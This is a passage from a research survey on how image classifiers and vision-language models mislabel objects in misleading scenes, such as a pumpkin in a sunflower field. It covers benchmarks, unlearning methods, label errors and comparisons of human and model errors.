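Using phrases as labels creates its own problems. *From What to How* (2025) identifies more than 220 failures in CLIP models. Some come from misleading visual cues, and others from words with two meanings ("crane"), compound names ("Egyptian cat") or writing in the picture. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers, but it did much worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the picture. A farm sign reading "sunflowers" next to the pumpkin might therefore mislead CLIP more than the field does.

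### Animals in easy and hard surroundings

The simplest test of CLIP shows it the same birds on different backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model labelled 88.3 per cent of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1 per cent on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1 per cent on land and 90.5 per cent on water. The model was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, not on the Waterbirds training set, so it probably learned the link between birds and backgrounds from the web. CLIP was also among the 35 models whose accuracy fell steadily on the graded backgrounds of ImageNet-OOC1k.

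Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary photographs. They built a collection called CounterAnimal in three steps:

1. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and discarded unclear ones.
2. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, choosing from 14 kinds such as snow, grass and sky.
3. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group for that animal, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

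The collection has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model's accuracy for polar bears was 97.6 per cent on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8 per cent in the sky and 41.8 per cent in trees.

The table gives the top-1 accuracy of several models when they could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Wang and colleagues used the model in the first row to choose the groups.

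| Model | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
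| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

All the models did worse on the hard photographs. Larger CLIP models and those trained on filtered pictures had smaller drops, but adding more unfiltered pictures did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classifiers were more robust than CLIP models on this collection, the opposite of what earlier tests had suggested.

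### Did the backgrounds cause the gap?

That last conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers chose the groups. They picked the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did worst, and other CLIP models were likely to share its weaknesses. ImageNet-A had the same problem with networks that resembled ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, because researchers had built earlier tests around the failures of ImageNet classifiers, but it still biases the comparison against CLIP. Among the most accurate models in the table, the gaps are similar anyway, at 9.4 points for CLIP and 7.7 for ConvNeXt. The collection is therefore better evidence that CLIP loses accuracy on some photographs than that it is less robust than ordinary classifiers.

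Another objection is that the easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate the causes. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, stops CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the picture's similarity to the chosen phrase falls. A separate program outlines the animal, which shows whether the most important patches are on it or in the background.

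The CLIP model the researchers tested mislabelled 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. They attributed only 6.2 per cent of the easy errors and 7.3 per cent of the hard errors to the background. These errors affected about 2.0 per cent of all easy photographs and 3.4 per cent of all hard ones, a difference of 1.4 points, while the overall error rates differed by 14.5 points. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

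This method probably underestimates the background's effect. Most of the similarity to "cheetah" may come from the animal's spotted coat, which supports "jaguar" almost as much. If grassland adds a little to "cheetah" and nothing to "jaguar", it decides the label even though the important patches are on the animal. To catch such cases, the researchers would have to measure the difference between the two similarities, as with the sunflower logit minus the pumpkin logit.

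*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports part of the objection with a different method, which separates the object from its background before classifying it. With or without this step, the gap between the groups stayed at about 10 points in one large CLIP model and about 6 in another, so backgrounds can't be its only cause in those models.

Agarwal and colleagues also made a more controlled collection called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing program to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. On these 33,000 pictures, a CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes, and by more than 50 points for three others. The editing program may also have changed some of the objects, and we can't tell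 how much of the loss came from that by comparing the edited pictures with the originals. The large differences between classes suggest that results for polar bears or vultures are weak evidence about pumpkins.

### Two ways a scene can affect a written answer

Many models that answer questions about images start with CLIP's image network or a similar one. This network produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the question and writes the answer piece by piece.

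The field in the pumpkin photograph could cause a mistake in how the model processes the image. If the image network has learned to link fields with sunflowers, it passes features that suggest a sunflower to the language model, which then starts from misleading evidence.

The field in the picture could also cause a mistake through the language model. Suppose the image network passes on features that are accurate but vague, indicating only something round and orange under leaves in a field of tall stalks. The language model has learned from text what people usually find in such a field, so it may write "sunflower" because that is a likely word. The image network and the language model can both contribute to the same wrong answer.

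*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes such errors as a conflict between evidence from the object and expectations from the scene. Suppose someone asks a model whether a picture of a pumpkin contains a sunflower. If the scene favours "yes" by 9:1 and the visible object favours "no" by 3:1, the combined odds are 3:1 for "yes", a probability of 75 per cent. If the pumpkin is large and sharp enough to favour "no" by 90:1, the probability of "yes" falls to 9 per cent. The paper also cites a theory that training that marks answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model trained this way would rely on the scene when it has little evidence about the object.

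### Early question-answering models

In an early broad test, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*) ran 14 models on 20 collections, including NICO++, which contains pumpkins and sunflowers. On NICO++, Gemini scored 89.7 per cent, CLIP 88.7, GPT-4V 88.0 and LLaVA 84.9. CogVLM scored only 6.6 per cent, but it scored 98.3 on another collection of common objects, so it may have had trouble with the long list of possible answers.

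The best scores are higher than the 58 to 80 per cent that an ordinary network achieved in unfamiliar NICO++ contexts. But the comparison isn't fair because, as the researchers suggest, large models may have learned from pictures with the same contexts. The researchers also found that the models' errors were scattered, with no consistent bias shared by all of them.

The study also found that a user can introduce a misleading cue in the question. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4V and Gemini a few labelled example pictures before each test picture. In one experiment, the examples of one category all came from one setting and the examples of another all came from a different setting, and the test pictures swapped the settings. This is like showing a model sunflowers in fields and pumpkins in kitchens, then asking about a pumpkin in a field.

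GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured handwritten digits fell from 89.6 to 49.0 per cent with two such examples, but recovered to 80.3 per cent with eight. On DomainNet, a collection of images of objects in several visual styles, it fell from 85.0 to 73.0 per cent with two examples but rose to 97.0 per cent with eight. The results are too erratic to predict what would happen with pumpkins, and both models are now old.

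### Objects where a model doesn't expect them

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the scene more directly, by changing the questions but not the pictures. They started with 50 easy questions about whether an object was present, half with the answer "yes". In those, they replaced the object with another one in the picture that fitted the scene less well, such as a vehicle instead of a bat on a baseball field. In the rest, they replaced the absent object with another absent one that fitted the scene better, such as a sheep instead of a truck in a farm scene with a cow.

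They scored the answers with F1, which combines how often a given answer is correct with the share of cases it finds. Guessing would score about 50. GPT-5 fell from 100 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, fell from 98 to 58. The researchers argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop because the pictures were identical. But the objects in question were different, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be much smaller than the bat.

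Their larger test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. For the "yes" questions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there. They kept objects that it rated unlikely. For the "no" questions, they used CLIP to find absent objects that would fit a similar photograph.

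A study tested 18 question-answering models and two object detectors. Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with an F1 score of 79.6. It missed about 25 per cent of the objects that were present and wrongly confirmed about 15 per cent of the absent objects it was asked about. GPT-5 scored 78.6 and missed about 29 per cent of the objects present. In one office photograph, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but missed a prominent train, and in a photograph of a baseball field it reported a ball that wasn't there.

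GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage because it was used to choose the questions, which go against its expectations. This is a milder problem than in ImageNet-A, because GPT-5 was not given the photographs. Object size doesn't seem to be the full explanation either. GPT-5 found 84 per cent of large objects and 68 per cent of small ones on ORIC-Bench, compared with 94 and 78 per cent on the older test that supplied the easy questions.

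Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on 600 questions of the same type, rewarding correct answers. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. The model correctly rejected 89.8 per cent of absent objects, up from 84.7, but found only 75.9 per cent of present objects, up from 74.6. The training mostly reduced false reports, so it would help more when a model reports a sunflower that isn't in the image than when it misses a pumpkin.

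### Inferring the scene from one object

The association between objects and scenes also works in the other direction, from object to scene. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig tested what two models, LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, could infer about a scene from one object on a grey background. The test used 2,392 object-scene pairs from 1,004 photographs of eight kinds of place, such as kitchens, bathrooms and forests.

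LLaVA chose the right scene for 58.6 per cent of the isolated objects and InternVL for 53.4 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. When the researchers accepted any scene in which the object had appeared, both scored about 85 per cent. Objects that occur mainly in one kind of scene were the most informative about the scene. LLaVA still chose the right scene for 41.8 per cent of the objects it had misnamed, and InternVL for 31.0 per cent, so identifying the scene doesn't depend entirely on naming the object correctly.

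The researchers also asked the models to name the object, with and without its background.

| Model | Whole photograph | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-13B | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 76% |

The background seems to have distracted LLaVA and helped InternVL. But the question offered eight answers: the correct object and one typical object from each of the other seven scenes. A model that recognised only the scene could often rule out the wrong answers, which may explain part of InternVL's advantage with the whole photograph. The test also used objects in their normal scenes, so it didn't measure how either model would do with a misleading background.

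### Unlearning the link between object and background

Another way to reduce these mistakes is to train a finished model to give up particular associations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), published in August 2026, calls its method PURGE. The most successful of its three versions on most tests works as follows:

1. A language model suggests things that often accompany an object, and a detector measures how strongly they appear in each picture.
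2. Pictures of the object without these cues form a "retain" set. Pictures with the cues but without the object form a "forget" set.
3. Further training keeps the answer "yes" likely for the retain set and makes it less likely for the forget set. The penalty is greatest where "yes" is still likely compared with the original model.

For sunflowers, the retain set would contain images of sunflowers in vases, and the forget set would contain images of empty fields. Images of sunflowers in fields would stay out of the training because they can't help the model separate the flower from the field.

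The researchers tested three question-answering models on their own collection, which is divided into four groups by whether the object and the cue are present. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.5% | 59.2% |

In another test, the researchers removed the object or chose pictures that had only its usual surroundings. Before unlearning, the model reported the missing object in 56 to 65 per cent of these pictures. Afterwards, this fell to 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the version of PURGE and the type of picture. For CLIP on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures rose from 44.9 to 79.6 per cent, while average accuracy barely changed.

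The experiments also give some evidence about where the association is stored. For LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the researchers left the image network unchanged and trained either the language model alone or both the language model and the connecting network. In LLaVA's picture descriptions, 23.6 per cent of the objects mentioned were not in the picture. Training the language model reduced this to 15.5 per cent, and training both reduced it to 6.6 per cent. The image network's features must therefore have contained much of the information needed to avoid these mistakes. This resembles the result on Waterbirds, where a new last layer corrected many errors without changing the features.

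Unlearning may also remove useful context. On a test of 2,400 questions about misleading cues, LLaVA corrected 464 earlier mistakes after unlearning and made 18 new ones. From those counts, the final accuracy would be 78.3 per cent, but elsewhere the paper gives 71.9 per cent for the same model and test, so it is unclear how far the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. Some of the starting scores also look low. Qwen3-VL-8B had scored 98 per cent on the 50 easy questions that Li and colleagues drew from a test, but it began at 79.1 per cent on the full test. The easy sample explains some of the difference, but part of PURGE's gain might come from learning how to answer the questions.

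The method also depends on a person or program suggesting the right cues and detecting them correctly. The researchers say it may work less well when the object is hard to separate from the background, as with a pumpkin half covered by leaves.

### What is known about current models

In August 2025, GPT-5 correctly answered all 50 questions about common objects in ordinary surroundings. A large pumpkin in sharp focus is probably easy for the leading models of 2026 too. A pumpkin in a field is also in its usual surroundings, unlike a train in an office. But this is an inference from other objects, and it may not hold for a small or partly hidden pumpkin.

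There appears to be no published test of the leading models of 2026 on objects in unusual settings, though a recent one could easily have been missed. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on a related problem, pictures that contradict common sense. It reports that models did poorly on objects that rarely occur with the rest of the scene, and that most scored around 30 per cent on questions about colour. But the commercial models it covers, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are older than GPT-5.

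*What Remains OOD?* (2026) tests 37 models and variants on 560 phrases for things in pictures and finds that many of the models still have trouble recognising some of these things. It does not test whether they recognise the same object against different backgrounds.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tests more recent models on tasks that require careful looking, such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6 per cent) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 solved only two, so it could work out few of the answers from the text alone. These results show that strong models can still miss visible details, but a model that miscounts shapes may have no difficulty telling a pumpkin from a sunflower.

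## What error patterns say about recognition and understanding

A model may name a pumpkin correctly even if it miscounts connected shapes or has no other information about pumpkins. Recognition means giving an object its correct name under stated conditions, such as a sharp photograph, an ordinary background and a list of labels that includes "pumpkin". A classifier that correctly labels 98 of 100 pumpkins on kitchen tables recognises pumpkins under those conditions. If it labels only 20 of 100 correctly in fields, it doesn't recognise them there. Neither figure shows whether it understands what a pumpkin is, because "understand" has several meanings that require different tests.

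### Four tests of understanding

Four of these meanings are specific enough to test:

1. The name stays the same when irrelevant things change. A pumpkin should still get the label "pumpkin" after someone moves it from a field to a table.
2. The name changes when something relevant changes. If an editor removes the flowers from a picture of sunflowers in a field, "sunflower" is no longer true and its score should collapse.
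3. The model can use knowledge of the object. It might answer that a pumpkin grows on a vine, or that one left outside all winter will rot.
4. The model notices that a scene is odd. A pumpkin at the top of a sunflower stalk should prompt a comment, even though pumpkins and stalks are both familiar.

A program that labels every picture "pumpkin" would pass the first test on pumpkins and fail the second, so neither test is much use alone. Both can be run on an ordinary classifier. The third can't, because a classifier returns only labels and scores, and on the fourth it can at most give a low score. All four can be run on a question-answering model, which may pass some and fail others.

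*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) divides philosophical accounts of understanding into two main families. In ability-based accounts, understanding consists of what a system can do, while in model-based accounts it consists of what is inside the system, such as a representation of how the parts of something depend on one another. The four tests measure abilities, so on a model-based account they provide only indirect evidence of understanding. The second test resembles a proposal by the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

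Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other uses Newton's laws, ignores air resistance and gets 76 per cent right. The table scores better, but it can't give an answer for a time it doesn't include, while the formula still can. Testing on new cases can therefore reveal a difference that isn't visible in the original score. A classifier that relies on fields is a little like the table, although it can label new photographs.

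Some accounts of understanding also require the right history or conscious experience. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, "strawberry" is only class 949, and the number's connection with strawberries comes from the photographs and the people who labelled them. Wrong labels can't show whether a system has conscious experience, so they are mainly evidence about its abilities.

Researchers also use "understanding" more narrowly. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) counts a "scene understanding error" when a model recognises a relevant object but leaves it out of its description. Recent models made few of these errors, but we can't infer from this how they would do on the four tests.

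### The mistakes left over in a strong classifier

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The model has 3 billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5 per cent on ImageNet. Experts in an earlier project had recorded more than one correct label for many of these pictures, so "desk" and "monitor" could both count as right. The model made 676 mistakes by those labels.

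Five reviewers examined the model's apparent errors and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. In 298 cases, or 44 per cent, they decided that the model's label was correct or unclear, or that the original label was faulty. The model had labelled one car a taxi, although only its yellow colour suggested that it was one. The reviewers confirmed the label by using a background cue themselves. They recognised a bridge behind the car, worked out the city, and found pictures of its taxis with the same model of car and style of number plate.

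The table shows how they sorted the other 378 mistakes. The numbers of pictures follow from the published percentages.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Pictures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar classes | 64.0% | 242 | a wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Choosing a similar class when the object's own class isn't on the list | 14.3% | 54 | a chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious cue | 13.8% | 52 | a desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer" |
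| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 30 | a stove labelled "hamper" |

A pumpkin labelled "sunflower" would probably belong in the third row, because pumpkins and sunflowers are not similar enough for the first. Mistakes in that row affected about three in every thousand pictures. They may be more common in pictures from other sources, where shortcuts that work on ImageNet are less likely to work.

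The 13.8 per cent is a poor estimate of how often backgrounds cause errors. The category is too broad because it also includes labels that seem to refer to some object in the picture but are unlike any of the correct ones. It would also miss cases where the background leads a model to confuse two similar animals or flowers, because the reviewers would have put those mistakes in the first row.

An image classifier can evidently be highly accurate and still make absurd mistakes. Of the model's 378 mistakes, 40.7 per cent were judged "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes. Yet on 1,000 pictures that people had also labelled, the model scored 97.8 per cent and the best person 97.4. That person did better on objects (99.0 per cent to the model's 98.1) but worse on plants and animals.

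Some of the absurd mistakes make more sense when compared with the training pictures. The model labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors "shovel". The ten training pictures with the closest features all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was outdoors. The outdoor setting seems to have misled the model, as the field did in the sunflower example, with the upright position as an additional cue.

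Vasudevan and colleagues repeated the review with a second, more accurate model. It corrected 209 of the first model's mistakes but made 170 new ones on pictures the first had labelled correctly. The share of spurious-cue mistakes was similar, at 12.9 per cent. A particular absurd label may therefore depend on the details of one model, even if strong models make that kind of mistake at similar rates.

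### Faulty labels in the test sets

The reviewers looked only at pictures where the model disagreed with the recorded labels, so they could not find cases where the model had repeated a faulty label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for faulty labels directly in ten well-known collections of pictures, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's probabilities. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where only a sample was checked. The researchers counted a label as faulty if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

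By this standard, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were faulty on average. ImageNet's validation set had 2,916 faulty labels among 50,000 pictures, or 5.8 per cent:

- For 1,428 pictures, most of the workers preferred the label that the program suggested.
- For 597, they thought that both labels applied.
- For 293, they thought that neither did.
- For the other 598, no answer had a majority.

CIFAR-100 had 585 faulty labels among 10,000 test pictures. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the examples that the program had not flagged.

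Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the original, faulty labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. If people had labelled pumpkins "sunflower" in both the training and the test pictures, a strong network could learn the mistake and be marked correct for repeating it.

A more recent relabelling changed the comparison between kinds of model. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures and allowed several labels for each. They found more than one correct label for 37.9 per cent of the pictures and none for 4.3 per cent. For about another 9.5 per cent, the original label was wrong but another ImageNet label was correct.

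With the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a question-answering model, rose from 76.4 to 82.4 per cent. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90 per cent, so the gap shrank from nearly 14 points to under 8. The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts several answers and counts any answer as correct when no label fits. EVA-02 presumably lost about as much by repeating faulty labels as it gained from the lenient scoring.

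### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can make the same number of mistakes on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which asks whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy would predict. If the first observer is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability

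expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The measure, written κ, compares this with the agreement that actually occurs:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 per cent. The table shows how κ depends on the number of pictures that both get wrong.

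| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), when a person and a classifier are equally accurate, a κ of 0.5 would result if the classifier copied the person's success or failure on half the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

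Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the pictures from the 2018 texture experiment, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, which is barely above chance. It was 0.08 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. But ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.71 with each other.

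Each mixed picture has two defensible answers, and people and networks tend to choose different ones, so the low κ is partly the same result as the original finding about texture. This can't be the whole explanation, because consistency between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings. On silhouettes, consistency was higher for networks with better ImageNet accuracy.

### How far to trust the gap

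A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose a person labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and a network labels 60 correctly. Even if the network fails on all five pictures that the person gets wrong, κ is only about 0.15. Two people usually have similar accuracy, so the limit on κ is higher when they are compared with each other.

The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference earlier work found between people and machines. They reanalysed results for 52 models and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but most differences between individual models were too small to be reliable. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of around 75 per cent.

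Later experiments still find a gap between models' errors and people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on a new collection of distorted pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy, so that a blurred picture and a low-contrast one could count as equally difficult. People's errors agreed more with other people's than with any model's. Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people across mild and severe distortions. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about whether convolutional networks or vision transformers are more similar to people under mild distortion.

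κ only takes account of whether each answer is right. If a person calls the pumpkin a melon and a classifier calls it a sunflower, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. Under mild distortion, several models came close to the level of agreement between people. So a model can fail on different pictures from people and still choose similar wrong labels on the pictures that both get wrong.

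### Different mistakes and missing understanding

A low κ shows that a model fails differently from people, but not that it lacks understanding. A program that copied a person's answers would have a κ of 1 with that person even if it had no knowledge of pumpkins. A person who can't tell red from green may misname different objects than other people do and still know what those objects are. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two observers use the same strategy.

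A model can also come to behave more like people without learning anything about objects. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that filtering out fine detail brings models' behaviour closer to people's, though the filter contains no information about pumpkins or sunflowers. In tests with silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) finds that giving the same answer as most people is not always the same as giving the correct answer.

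Models now outperform people on some kinds of damaged images. When a model correctly labels images that people get wrong, its pattern of errors differs from theirs, but nobody would call that difference a lack of understanding.

The two claims about the pumpkin need different evidence. Testing whether the classifier fails differently from people requires showing people the same photographs under comparable conditions. If they also said "sunflower", that would count against the claim. Testing whether the classifier understands pumpkins in one of the four senses requires only the classifier's own answers. The first of these tests needs only the same pumpkin on several backgrounds.

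### An elephant in the living room

Many people take strange errors as evidence that machines don't understand what they label. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* (2018) describes an experiment by Amir Rosenfeld, John Tsotsos and Richard Zemel. They gave a network a photograph of a man playing a video game in a living room, and it correctly found a chair, a couch, a television and some books. When they pasted in an elephant, the network labelled the chair "couch" and the elephant "chair", and no longer found a nearby cup. In some trials it missed the books or labelled the elephant "sheep". Adding the elephant also affected how the network handled objects far from it.

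The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that the study was a reminder that deep learning isn't really that deep. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that such unhumanlike mistakes are a sign that machines don't grasp the meaning of what they process. By this reasoning, anyone who understood what a chair was would still call it a chair after an elephant appeared across the room.

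The network clearly failed the first test on these pictures, because the elephant was irrelevant to the chair. It is harder to conclude that the network had no understanding at all, because understanding comes in degrees, as Chen and colleagues point out, and the same network had named most of the room correctly. The elephant was also a pasted cut-out, so unnatural edges or lighting may have contributed to the error.

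If the argument applies to the pumpkin classifier, its label for the same pumpkin should change repeatedly as the background changes. A label that stayed correct on nearly every background and was wrong in only one photograph would count against the argument. A question-answering model can also be tested for mistakes that go beyond the name, such as whether it still answers "sunflower" when asked to look closely and then describes petals and seeds that aren't there.

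### Taking a second look

Tsotsos suggests that people avoid such mistakes partly because they notice when a scene is confusing and look again. Someone who glimpses a blue circle and a red square may mix up the colours. But they can often tell that something is unclear, and on a second look will focus only on the colour of the square. The network in the elephant experiment passed information forward through its layers once and could not go back. By the last layer, features from any part of the picture could affect any label.

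This explanation predicts that a second look at the right part of the picture would correct the pumpkin's label. Some evidence supports this. In 2025, Janouskova and colleagues used object boxes to direct the classifier to one part of the picture, which nearly tripled accuracy on photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. But a separate program selected that part, and the classifier did not have to detect its own errors.

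Asking a model to check its work has had mixed results. *From Seeing to Reporting* (October 2026) tested models that list the objects in a picture and then review their own lists. On pictures of computer screens, the models confirmed true and false items at nearly the same rate, so reviewing brought no net gain. On another collection, it helped two of the three models. More reasoning can also make the lists worse. On 20 screens, GPT-6.1's default setting added an average of 16.3 false items per screen and did not reduce the number of missed items.

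These reviews used the same view of the picture, whereas Tsotsos describes returning to a particular detail. They are evidence against the idea that any second pass will help, but not against his more specific explanation. A classifier that labelled pumpkins correctly in many unusual places with a single forward pass would be a stronger objection, because it would show that a second look is not always necessary.

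### What a test lets a model show

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has replied to arguments based on strange errors by distinguishing competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A person who knows the answer may still fail because the light is poor or the answer sheet has no suitable box. Similarly, a classifier may label a pumpkin "sunflower" because the picture is tiny or "pumpkin" isn't on its list of labels.

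Kisel and colleagues showed that a test's format can change a model's measured accuracy. They gave LLaVA-OneVision, a question-answering model, a list of 1,000 class names. Its accuracy by the new labels was 52.8 per cent when they counted any answer outside the list as wrong, and 62.8 per cent when they matched such answers to the nearest class name. It reached 70.6 per cent when they let the model describe the picture freely and then matched its answer to a class. The pictures and the model were the same, so the difference of almost 18 points came from how the researchers asked the question and scored the answer. For GPT-4o, however, free answers lowered accuracy slightly, so no single format is fairest to every model.

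Performance can also make a system seem more competent than it is. In the NICO++ collection, an autumn setting is evidence for "pumpkin", so a classifier that relied on fallen leaves could label a pumpkin correctly while using little information from the pumpkin itself. People who excuse a classifier's mistakes by saying it has hidden competence should be equally willing to question its correct labels.

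If the reply is right, removing an obstacle will correct the label. If the classifier labels the image "pumpkin" once the photograph is larger, or once that label is on the list, then it was more capable than the original test showed. If it still chooses "sunflower" for a large, sharp pumpkin on a plain background, with "pumpkin" available, few obstacles remain that could explain the error. Researchers need to name the suspected obstacle before the test. Otherwise they can blame every failure on some other feature of the test, and no result could count against the classifier's competence.

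### People who have 63 milliseconds

Another reply is that people also make such mistakes under the right conditions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether patterns designed to mislead networks would also mislead people. For each picture, they calculated a faint pattern that pushed ten convolutional networks towards a chosen wrong label. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the human eye does, to make the pattern more likely to work on people.

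Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flashes of visual noise. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers compared three versions of each picture: the original, one with the misleading pattern, and one with the same pattern upside down. The upside-down pattern disturbs the picture about as much as the upright one, but it changed two test networks' labels in fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases.

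On average, people made more mistakes with the misleading pattern than with either other version. Among the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate with the pattern than with the original, and 22 were less accurate with it than with the upside-down version.

In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed networks towards "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the label that the pattern pushed networks towards more than half the time. The bias was statistically clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

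The patterns generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. This fits Tsotsos's explanation, since a very short glimpse leaves little time for a second look. But Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with more time may be vulnerable to different patterns, which these networks could not have produced.

The experiment shows that people and networks share some weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about pumpkins in fields because the researchers used artificial patterns instead of misleading scenery. They removed cat and dog pictures with large lawns or fields, since nearly all of those showed dogs and people could have used the colour as a clue. A direct test would show people pictures of pumpkins in fields and on plain grey for the same short time, with "pumpkin" and "sunflower" as the choices. If people chose "sunflower" no more often when they saw the field, the comparison with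 people would not help to excuse the classifier's mistake.

### Evidence that a model has but does not use

A model can also contain good evidence for the right answer and still give the wrong one. Found-but-lost errors and the results of retraining the last layer are both examples. *FREAK* (2026) reports something similar for question-answering models. It first asked them about normal pictures, then repeated the questions with pictures edited to contradict common sense. The models correctly answered only a third to a half of the questions about the edited pictures. When an edit led to an error, *FREAK* examined how the probabilities of the four possible answers had changed, and concluded that the models could detect the edit but still chose the wrong option.

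For the pumpkin classifier, this reply predicts that retraining the last layer alone would correct the label. A failure would count against it.

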